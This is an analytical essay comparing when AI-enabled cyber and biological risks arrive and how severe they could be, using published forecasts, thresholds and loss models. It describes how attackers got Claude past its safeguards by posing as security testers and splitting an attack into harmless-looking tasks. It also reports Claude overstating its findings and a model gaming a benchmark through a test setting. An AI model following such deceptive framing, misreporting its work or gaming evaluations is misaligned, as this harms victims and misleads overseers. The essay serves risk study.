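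Applying one standard to both cyber and biological risk can therefore change which comes first. If the standard is that a model helps a beginner carry out a known kind of attack, cyber may well have met it before February 2026, since Anthropic found lone individuals running campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. If the standard is that the model does the whole job, cyber met it in 2026 at the latest, and biology has not met it yet.

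ASL-3 is an even weaker basis for comparing the two risks. Its deployment measures target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so Anthropic's May 2025 announcement contains no verdict on cyber risk. Biological risk may rank ahead of cyber risk partly because companies decided to look for it first.

A fairer comparison would use the dates on which developers claimed to have evidence. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Mythos demonstrated its cyber abilities that spring. By this measure, biology's lead at the lower level shrinks from seven months to very little, and cyber is clearly ahead at the upper level.

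### The first harmful use

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and published the report in November, so September is the better date for the event.

The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The attackers told Claude they were testing defences for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one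 example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes, mainly reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Claude also exaggerated. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

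The documented damage is the theft of login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. There are signs that the group passed its access on to other teams. Anthropic gives no financial figure and reports no deaths or interrupted services, so the case establishes first use but provides little evidence about severity. The losses from later operations are clearer. For example, the Russian group that had AI rebuild its malware also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

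If harmful use is defined broadly, GTG-1002 was probably not the first case. Anthropic had already identified intrusions in June 2025 in which people used Claude but directed the work themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't belong on this timeline, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company.

No biological attack has been publicly confirmed to have used AI. Transformer wrote in early 2026 that AI-enabled biological attacks "haven't happened yet", and none of Anthropic's five cases of suspect research is a confirmed attack. The absence of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that no large attack has happened. It is weaker evidence against small or failed attempts, particularly if the people involved ran an open model on their own computers, where no company could see what they asked.

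### The first catastrophe

Neither AI-enabled cyber risk nor AI-enabled biological risk has led to a publicly documented catastrophe. This is hardly in doubt if a catastrophe means what OpenAI calls severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The Belfer Center's $1 billion threshold leaves more room for doubt about cyber risk. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. A hypothetical breach that cost $100 for each of 10 million passengers would reach the threshold. Nobody has published such a total for an AI-assisted attack, but these costs emerge slowly and are spread over many victims, so an attack could pass $1 billion some time before anyone added them up.

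### How near each one is

The best evidence on cyber risk comes from tests on simulated networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built one in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. An AI system at first completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, then in 6 of 10 in a later test.

Ten runs is a small sample. If nothing had improved, the second ten runs would still include at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. A real improvement is still plausible, and small gains at each step compound over a long attack. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% would only require reliability per step to rise from about 96% to 98%. A model can therefore go from almost never finishing such an attack to usually finishing it without a large change in skill.

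AISI's result leaves out most of the steps between a capability and a catastrophe. It doesn't show how well the model would do against a security team that detects the intrusion and responds, or whether an attacker could get past the developer's safeguards to use the model this way. It also doesn't measure how much harm an attack would cause, because a simulated network has no customers or patients.

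The most direct evidence for biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which the non-profit Active Site published in early 2026. The researchers gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks and let some use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. According to Transformer, participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

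The result rests on few successes, about four in one group and five in the other if the groups were about equal in size. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial is compatible with AI having more than doubled a novice's chances. It does count against very large uplift, such as a tenfold increase, at least for those models and tasks.

The trial also did not cover sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about them than about novices. In tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. The trial did not cover release planning either, which Jasper Götting of SecureBio says is less well understood than laboratory work. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models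 seems to have appeared.

### Why cyber progress is easier to see

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But AI models from about the same time gave the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial no measurable help. Biological capability therefore arrived in spring 2025 if the test is the measure, but had not arrived if the trial is. Cyber evidence can conflict too, but testers can settle the matter much more directly by letting the model attack a system and seeing whether it gets in.

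OpenAI tested Astra's cyber capabilities directly but relied on proxies for its biological ones. OpenAI reports that Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser, which ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. In another test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests such as predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, which the company hopes will track the ability to design something dangerous. Astra scored 0.42 on that test, against a marker of 0.75 for possible Critical capability. For three of the four such tests now in use, OpenAI says that choosing the marker "is difficult", and it based the choice partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

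Stand-in tests can fail in unexpected ways. OpenAI retired a test of picking out proteins that would bind to a target, partly because early versions of a model had worked out the number of correct answers from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true". In cyber testing, Astra's perfect score on a public set of known software flaws may partly reflect memorization, though OpenAI could at least check that result against flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

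The difference shows in how long OpenAI took to resolve the uncertainty behind each precaution. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber. It had decided 25 days later. In biology, it began treating a product as High in July 2025, and in December 2025 it was still describing a newer model as "on the cusp" of giving novices dangerous help.

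First use is also easier to see in cyber than in biology. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. That leaves researchers with very little evidence about whether lack of knowledge is what has held attackers back.

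Slower testing in biology can make cyber risk seem to arrive earlier, relative to biological risk, than it does. Suppose AI reached the same level of danger in both fields on 1 January. Testers demonstrate it in cyber on a practice network by 1 February, but the laboratory trial that would reveal it in biology doesn't produce results until 1 October. Anyone going by the results would put biology eight months behind. Safeguards can add to the effect. SecureBio notes that some newer models score lower in biology than older ones in the same family because they refuse risky tasks, although the overall trend is still upwards.

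A company that can't measure a danger well may add safeguards early as a precaution, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Its announcement then makes biological risk look further along than anyone has shown. Dating biological risk by safeguard announcements therefore probably puts it too early, and dating it by demonstrations probably puts it too late, though nobody knows by how much in either case.

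Even so, some of cyber's lead at the upper level looks real. OpenAI's cyber rating rose from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for Astra, while the scores for predicting cell entry and on a test of engineered viral shells stayed about the same. Poor tests might hide some progress in biology, but it would be surprising if they hid a jump of the same size.

### Stating timing as a probability by a date

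The evidence is too uneven to support "cyber comes first", and "biology may soon follow" is too vague to be informative. A usable statement about timing includes the event, its threshold, a deadline, a probability and any assumptions about safeguards. An example, with an invented figure, is "There is a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 someone will have used AI in a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, if companies keep their present safeguards." The Five Eyes agencies' timeframe of "months" has neither a probability nor a deadline.

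The same form works for events that may already have happened. It is still uncertain whether ChatGPT agent could help a novice make a weapon in July 2025, and a forecaster can put a probability on it. "No definitive evidence" is compatible with either a 5% or a 60% chance, so publishing a probability would have given the public more information than the label did.

A single deadline is seldom enough to establish which risk comes first. If a forecaster gives risk A a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance by the end of 2036, and gives risk B 5% and 45%, then A is more likely to cause a catastrophe by the first date and B by the second. Asking for the expected year would hide this difference, and the chance of a catastrophe from A may never exceed 50%, however late the deadline.

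If a forecaster has only an annual rate *r*, the probability of at least one event within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). For example, a rate of 0.05 a year gives a probability of about 39% within ten years. The formula assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful here because better models would raise it and better defences would lower it.

The forecaster should also say whether the event itself or its public confirmation has to come before the deadline. Anthropic reported GTG-1002 about two months after detecting it. Confirmation could take far longer after a biological attack, because investigators might have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate and then that AI had helped. A forecast for the end of 2028 might therefore not be scorable until well into 2029 or later.

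## Measuring how bad each could be in comparable units

A forecast of "a catastrophe by the end of 2028" needs a definition of catastrophe, and most published definitions have two thresholds, one for casualties and one for financial losses. Cyberattacks mostly cost money, through theft, idle factories and rebuilt networks, whereas people fear biological attacks mainly for the deaths they could cause. Judging whether a $10 billion cyberattack is worse than a pathogen that kills 3,000 people requires deciding how large a financial loss is as bad as one death.

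Comparing deaths with financial losses in a single unit requires a value per death, expressed in money. Anyone unwilling to choose one can rank the two risks twice, once by deaths and once by financial losses. If the same risk leads both rankings, the value per death doesn't affect the order. If each risk leads one ranking, more data won't settle the order, because the remaining disagreement is about how to weigh deaths against money.

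Governments routinely choose such values. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure reflects what people give up to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

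Agencies disagree about these values. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance that it had published less than two years earlier, citing flaws in the evidence and "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits". The Department of Transportation's figure is for Americans. The same method gives lower values in poorer countries because people there have less to spend on safety, and many people would refuse to give those deaths less weight. Economists developed the method for small risks, such as those from a badly designed road, so it may not apply to an event that kills a large part of a population. Still, $14.2 million is useful for checking thresholds with no stated value.

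### The value per death behind each threshold

Dividing a threshold's money limit by its people limit gives the value per death at which the two losses would be equally bad. The table shows this value for two state laws, OpenAI's policy and a survey of 272 AI experts. California's limits come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, and New York's come from the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey.

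| Threshold | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $100 million, if 2,000 people correspond to $200 billion |
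| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion in financial loss | $100,000 |

The implied values differ by a factor of 1,000. At $14.2 million per death, $1 billion is as bad as about 70 deaths, so the two state laws are roughly consistent with the official figure. But $100 billion is as bad as about 7,000 deaths, far fewer than the survey's million.

None of these bodies necessarily endorses the value per death that its limits imply. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, analysed by a State Assembly committee, set the limits at 100 people and $1 billion, which implies $10 million per death. New York's act also had a limit of 100 deaths in December 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the two acts, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which takes effect in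 January 2027, has California's limit of 50, as another law firm explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both legislatures doubled the implied value of a death by halving the casualty limit and keeping the money limit the same. They may only have wanted a lower threshold for casualties, and New York may have wanted to match California. Both laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, which no value per death can reflect.

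Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The lower levels of their scale have the same problem with money. "Substantial" harm goes up to 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty, while "severe" harm goes up to 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. An expert who pictured money when thinking of cyberattacks and deaths when thinking of pathogens would therefore have required much more harm from biology for the same rating.

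OpenAI has a second, far lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company complies with the new laws, covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss. A $5 billion cyberattack could therefore meet this threshold but fall far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. The higher threshold may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

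OpenAI also says in the compliance document that it prioritizes biological tests "due to the higher potential severity of biological threats". The sentence is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyber has its own section, so OpenAI was not ranking biology above cyber.

### What the word "or" does

An event can pass any of these thresholds through casualties or property damage alone. Suppose a cyberattack destroys $1.2 billion of property and hurts nobody, while a pandemic kills 20 million people. Both exceed SB 53's limits, so they would count equally in a tally of events above those limits.

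The problem remains even with the survey's higher limits. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power. The state counted 246 deaths, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. At the upper end of that range, the storm would count as catastrophic on the survey's scale, as would an event that killed several million people.

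A pandemic may also meet the survey's financial threshold for catastrophe long before it kills a million people. In April 2020, when governments had confirmed about 120,000 deaths from COVID-19, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast a loss of about $9 trillion in world output over two years. That loss was 90 times the survey's financial threshold, while the death toll was about an eighth of its threshold for deaths. So if two experts both gave biology a 10% chance of catastrophe, one could be thinking of a costly outbreak and the other of a million deaths.

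The state laws also set conditions that affect biological and cyber harm unequally. Under SB 53, a biological attack can count if a model gave a person expert-level assistance, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the espionage operation by GTG-1002, people gave approval between Claude's stretches of work, so a similar operation might not count even if it cost $2 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a thousand separate extortion cases of $5 million each would not count. New York's law also excludes falls in share prices. A tally of catastrophes under these laws would probably miss much of the harm from cyberattacks.

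A forecaster can avoid most of this by estimating deaths and dollars separately and giving a probability at several levels of each, for example 100, 10,000 and 1 million deaths. That produces one curve of the kind Kaplan and Garrick proposed for each unit.

### What past events have cost

The table lists documented losses from past cyber and biological events to give a sense of scale. The cyber events are NotPetya, malware that the Russian military released in Ukraine in 2017 and that spread worldwide, and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The biological events include two smaller ones as well as COVID-19, because COVID-19 alone would give a misleading picture of biological losses.

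| Event | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 (attack) | 5 | About $320 million for decontamination alone |
| SARS, 2003 (natural outbreak) | 774 | About $40 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 (attack) | None known | More than $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (accident) | None established | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone |
| COVID-19 | About 14.9 million in 2020 and 2021 | About $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024 |

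The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate that Greenberg (2018) reported in Wired's *The Untold Story of NotPetya*. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the CrowdStrike losses for Fortune 500 companies excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total must be higher. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) added up the costs of the anthrax clean-up, and Lee and McKibbin (2004) modelled the cost of SARS. The COVID-19 death toll is the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths, and the output loss is the IMF's estimate from January 2022.

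COVID-19 was far worse than either cyber event on both scales, so ranking them doesn't require a dollar value per death. That value does affect whether the pandemic looks like mainly a loss of life or mainly an economic loss. At $14.2 million each, the deaths come to about $212 trillion, 15 times the lost output. At the $100,000 implied by the survey, they come to $1.5 trillion, well below the lost output. SARS was mainly an economic event at either value, since its economic losses were about $52 million per death.

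None of these figures is an estimate of an AI-enabled attack. A state's military carried out NotPetya without modern AI, against the computers of 2017. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, and nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs. Attackers with the same access might do more damage, or they might never get that access. Nobody has shown that COVID-19 began as an attack, and its toll depended on how governments and the public responded. People also remember these events because they were so large, and the average cyber or biological attack is much smaller.

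### How quickly large events become rare

Tail harm depends on how fast probability falls as losses grow. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. They found that the chance of more than *x* deaths falls roughly in proportion to *x*^(−α), with α at about 0.6, so an epidemic with ten times as many deaths is only about four times as rare. When α is below 1, the average is infinite unless something limits the losses. The world's population limits deaths, so Cirillo and Taleb included that limit in their estimate. With an α of 0.6 and such a limit, events within a factor of ten of the limit account for about 60% of expected deaths.

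Corral (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and thought the evidence inconclusive. He simulated deaths from a log-normal distribution, in which events become much rarer at very large sizes, and could not distinguish the results from the historical record.

Research on cyber losses has produced a similar disagreement. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the people whose personal data was lost in each breach and found an α of about 0.7. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well. Financial losses are also very uneven. In the 994 cyber incidents that Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) analysed, the average loss was about $40 million and the median was under $2 million.

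The exponents of 0.6 and 0.7 describe how quickly events become rarer as they grow, whatever the unit. They don't show that the two tails are about equally dangerous, because one leaked record is nothing like one death. They do suggest that in both channels a few events may cause most of the harm, so an average from ordinary years could be far too low.

Even the exponents are uncertain, because there are few large events. A common estimate of α from *k* events has a standard error of about α/√*k*. With 25 events and an estimate of 0.6, the 95% range is about 0.36 to 0.84. At the lower exponent, about 8% of events would be more than 1,000 times larger than the smallest one in the sample, and at the upper one, about 0.3% would be. That is an almost thirtyfold difference from sampling error alone. The past may also be a poor guide here, because the epidemics cover 2,500 years of changing medicine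 and travel, the breaches cover about a decade of changing software, and neither set includes attackers with capable AI.

Insurers avoid curve fitting by modelling scenarios. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled both a cyberattack and a pandemic, measuring each by lost world output over five years. A cyberattack on a major payments system would cost $3.5 trillion on average across three levels of severity, and a pandemic would cost about $13.6 trillion. The ranges overlap, since the most severe version of the cyberattack would cost $16 trillion. But the scenarios are invented, and choosing a different cyberattack could change the result a great deal. Lost output also leaves out nearly all of the harm of a death, so it understates whichever risk kills more people relative to the other.

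### Could a cyberattack be as bad?

One argument that a cyberattack could be catastrophic is that many systems can fail together. One faulty file caused the CrowdStrike outage, during which Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they studied. An attacker with an unknown flaw in equally common software could hit hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time, and keep attacking during the recovery. OpenAI lists a lone actor causing catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems among the consequences of Critical cyber capability, though it gives no number of deaths.

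Hackers can also cut off power and damage machines. In December 2015, attackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for only a few hours. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers destroyed a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands. Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre drew on this sort of attack for the scenario in *Business Blackout* (2015). In it, malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without power, at an estimated cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

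The death toll from a blackout depends mostly on how long it lasts. Anderson and Bell (2012) attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003, which lasted a day or two. That is about 11 deaths per million residents, and at the same rate a blackout affecting 93 million people would kill about 1,000. Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is a better guide to a long blackout. Some residents had no electricity for most of a year, and Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) estimated 2,975 extra deaths in roughly the first five months, or about 900 per million. At that rate, about 84,000 of the 93 million people would die.

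That figure could be too high, because it includes deaths from the storm itself. It could also be too low, because Puerto Rico received outside help, and a country whose grid, fuel supply and hospitals all failed together might get much less. A million deaths in this scenario would require a death rate about 12 times Puerto Rico's. Nobody can rule that out, but no cyberattack has come close to causing such a collapse.

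Evidence from cyberattacks on hospitals suggests smaller death tolls. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no measurable rise in deaths in English hospitals from the 2017 WannaCry attack. Indirect deaths are hard to detect, so the true tolls are probably higher, but they would have to be several orders of magnitude higher to resemble a pandemic's.

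Cyber risk is more likely to match biological risk when harm is measured in money. At $14.2 million per death, the $3.5 trillion payments attack is equivalent to about 246,000 deaths, and the $16 trillion version to about 1.1 million. If both the scenario and the value per death are right, the worst cyberattacks would be comparable to a serious epidemic, though still not to COVID-19.

### Why biology could be worse

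A pathogen that spreads between people can cause harm far beyond the place of its release. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people when the world had fewer than 2 billion. OpenAI expects that a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones "could cause millions of deaths", with few safeguards available to society. Amodei also puts biological risk well ahead of cyber risk in potential deaths.

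Human activity probably caused the 1977 influenza pandemic. The strain that reappeared that year was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which suggests it had been stored frozen in between. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, consider a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident much more plausible than a deliberate release. A common estimate is that the pandemic killed 700,000 people. The episode shows that a strain released by people can spread worldwide, but it isn't evidence about whether a terrorist could obtain or make one.

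Cyber and biological harm can both spread rapidly. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, much faster than any disease spreads. The bigger difference is in recovery. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, and nearly all the affected machines were working again within about ten days, though technicians had to repair many by hand. A company can also restore a wiped computer if it has a backup. After scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, Britain took 11 months to begin mass vaccination. By then governments had reported more than 1.5 million deaths, none of which could be reversed.

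Delay does so much harm because infections multiply. If each patient infects two others every five days, a response that starts 30 days late has to deal with 64 times as many new infections in each round. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, and vaccine makers may be faster next time. But even governments' 100-day goal for a new vaccine would leave time for 20 rounds of infection.

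This applies only to agents that spread easily from person to person. Past biological attackers mostly used agents that don't, and their attacks were small. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax and tried to use botulinum toxin in the 1990s without any known deaths, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. If AI mainly helps people repeat attacks of that kind, the average biological attack could easily do less harm than the average large cyberattack. The claim that biology is worse therefore depends on whether AI can help someone acquire and release a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, which is harder than the tasks in most tests of uplift.

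## Combining timing and severity in one ranking

Even if AI can give that help, the danger also depends on how often someone uses it and succeeds. An annual rate (the average number of events a year) connects timing with severity, because a higher rate makes an early first event more likely and leads to more events, and so more harm, over any period.

Insurers model rare disasters by separating the number of events in a period from the size of each loss. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies this approach to AI catastrophes, including a biological weapon designed with AI help. With estimates of both, one can calculate which risk is likely to come first, which does more harm on average, and which is more likely to cause a very large loss.

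### The formulas

Suppose that cyber events above a given size happen at a constant rate of r_c a year, biological events above the same size happen at a constant rate of r_b a year, and neither kind affects the other.

| Question | Formula |
|---|---|
| How likely is a cyber event to come first? | r_c / (r_c + r_b) |
| How much harm should one expect in a year? | r × m, where m is the mean loss per event |
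| How likely is at least one loss above x within H years? | 1 − exp(−H × r × s), where s is the share of events with losses above x |

In any given week, the chance of a cyber event is proportional to r_c and the chance of a biological event is proportional to r_b. The first event is therefore a cyber event with probability r_c / (r_c + r_b), whichever week it occurs in. This probability doesn't depend on the loss per event, so evidence about deaths or financial losses doesn't affect it.

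The last formula is the same as the one for at least one event within a period, except that it counts only the large events. If events happen r times a year and a share s of them cause losses above x, then losses above x happen r × s times a year.

### An example with invented numbers

All the inputs in this example are invented. Both channels include only events that cause at least $10 billion of harm, with each death valued at $10 million.

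| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Mean loss per event | $30 billion | 1 million deaths, or $10 trillion |
| Chance of coming first | 95% | 5% |
| Expected annual harm | $6 billion | $100 billion |

On these numbers, a cyber event will almost certainly come first, but the expected harm from biological events is about 17 times as great. A cyber event happens every five years on average and a biological event once a century, but the average biological event is more than 300 times as harmful.

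Changing any one of these inputs far enough reverses the ranking by expected harm:

- a biological rate below 0.06% a year, or about one event in 1,700 years;
- a mean cyber loss above $500 billion;
- a value per death below $600,000.

Valuing each death at $100,000, as one expert survey's thresholds imply, reduces biology's expected harm to $1 billion a year, one-sixth of cyber's. But the biology figure counts only deaths. If the average biological event also cost more than $500 billion in lost output, biology would rank first again, and COVID-19 cost far more than that.

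The size of loss that someone cares about can also reverse the order. Suppose that 0.5% of the cyber events and 30% of the biological events do more than $1 trillion of harm. The chances of at least one such loss in ten years are then:

| Loss | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Above $10 billion | 86% | 9.5% |
| Above $1 trillion | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The size of the loss affects even which risk is likely to come first. In this example, trillion-dollar cyber events occur at a rate of 0.1% a year and trillion-dollar biological events at 0.3%, so a biological event of that size has a 75% chance of coming before a cyber one.

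The choice of horizon has little effect on the ranking unless the horizon is short. Suppose that biological risk is zero for the next two years, because AI isn't yet good enough, and then starts at its full rate. Cyber leads in total expected harm over any horizon up to about 2.1 years, and biology leads over any longer one. Harm per event is so much greater for biology that its total catches up with cyber's about seven weeks after the biological risk begins.

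### Published estimates for biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Respondents estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

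Most respondents expected AI to pass that test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025. A later survey gives reason to doubt that this result raised the experts' estimate to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes forecasts that the institute collected from 77 people some months after o3's result. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. After learning that AI had given novices no measurable help in Active Site's laboratory trial, 65 of them answered again, and the median was 0.2%.

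The surveys had different respondents, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But the experts in the earlier survey may have treated success on the test as a sign of much broader ability. People may also give higher numbers when asked to imagine a dangerous capability than after it arrives and nothing dramatic follows. Either way, 1.5% is a poor estimate of the present risk.

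*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, contains the most detailed published model. It covers lone attackers and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have the relevant education, how many of them could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. His AI scenario assumes that AI models enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and can also help plan an attack.

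| Annual chance of a human-caused epidemic | Without the AI capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, before the trial results, with a fivefold gain in novices' success as the AI case | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti, with 90% range | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers of Righetti, with 90% range | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

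In Righetti's AI scenario, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. He thinks most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. For that group, he assumes about 0.3 attempts a year per million people. Nobody can measure such a rate well. Transformer reports that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet attacks remain extremely rare, which at least suggests that the rate is low.

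The two surveys estimate how often epidemics would occur but not the average loss from each, so they can't rank the risks on their own. At $10 million per death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $1 trillion of harm, and the survey median of 0.3% a year happens to equal the invented rate for trillion-dollar biological events. If every epidemic counted in that rate killed only 100,000 people, the expected harm would be $3 billion a year, half of the invented cyber figure. If the average were 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's central estimate, it would be $75 billion a year. Biology ranks above cyber if the average is above 200,000 deaths.

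The disagreement among forecasters is even larger. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers given before the trial results ran from 0.005% to 1%. Even with an average of 2.5 million deaths, the lower figure gives expected harm of only about $1.3 billion a year. So at least a quarter of these forecasters would have to rank cyber first if they accepted the other inputs.

### Published estimates for cyber

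Cyber rates are based on a longer record. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing $1 billion or more, and insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events of the same kind. It finds that each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times rarer, and estimates that an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion happens about once in 206 years.

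A list of 24 events in 30 years means 0.8 a year. Dividing by five to seven gives 0.11 to 0.16 events a year above $10 billion, a little below the invented 0.20. The expected harm depends on the largest loss the curve includes. If frequency falls sixfold at each step, events between $1 billion and $100 billion would cost about $5 billion a year, and extending the curve to $1 trillion would raise that to about $10 billion. So $6 billion a year is a reasonable figure for past cyber catastrophes.

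The frequency of very large events is much less certain. Applying the same slope to the 24 historical events gives a loss above $100 billion every 31 to 61 years instead of every 206, so the estimate can change severalfold depending on which events anchor the curve.

These figures describe a period when attackers mostly lacked capable AI. The best published source on the effect of AI is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Worms are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and the paper considers those that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives extensive control of a machine without any action by its user.

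They asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months, using freely downloadable models without safeguards. The median chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

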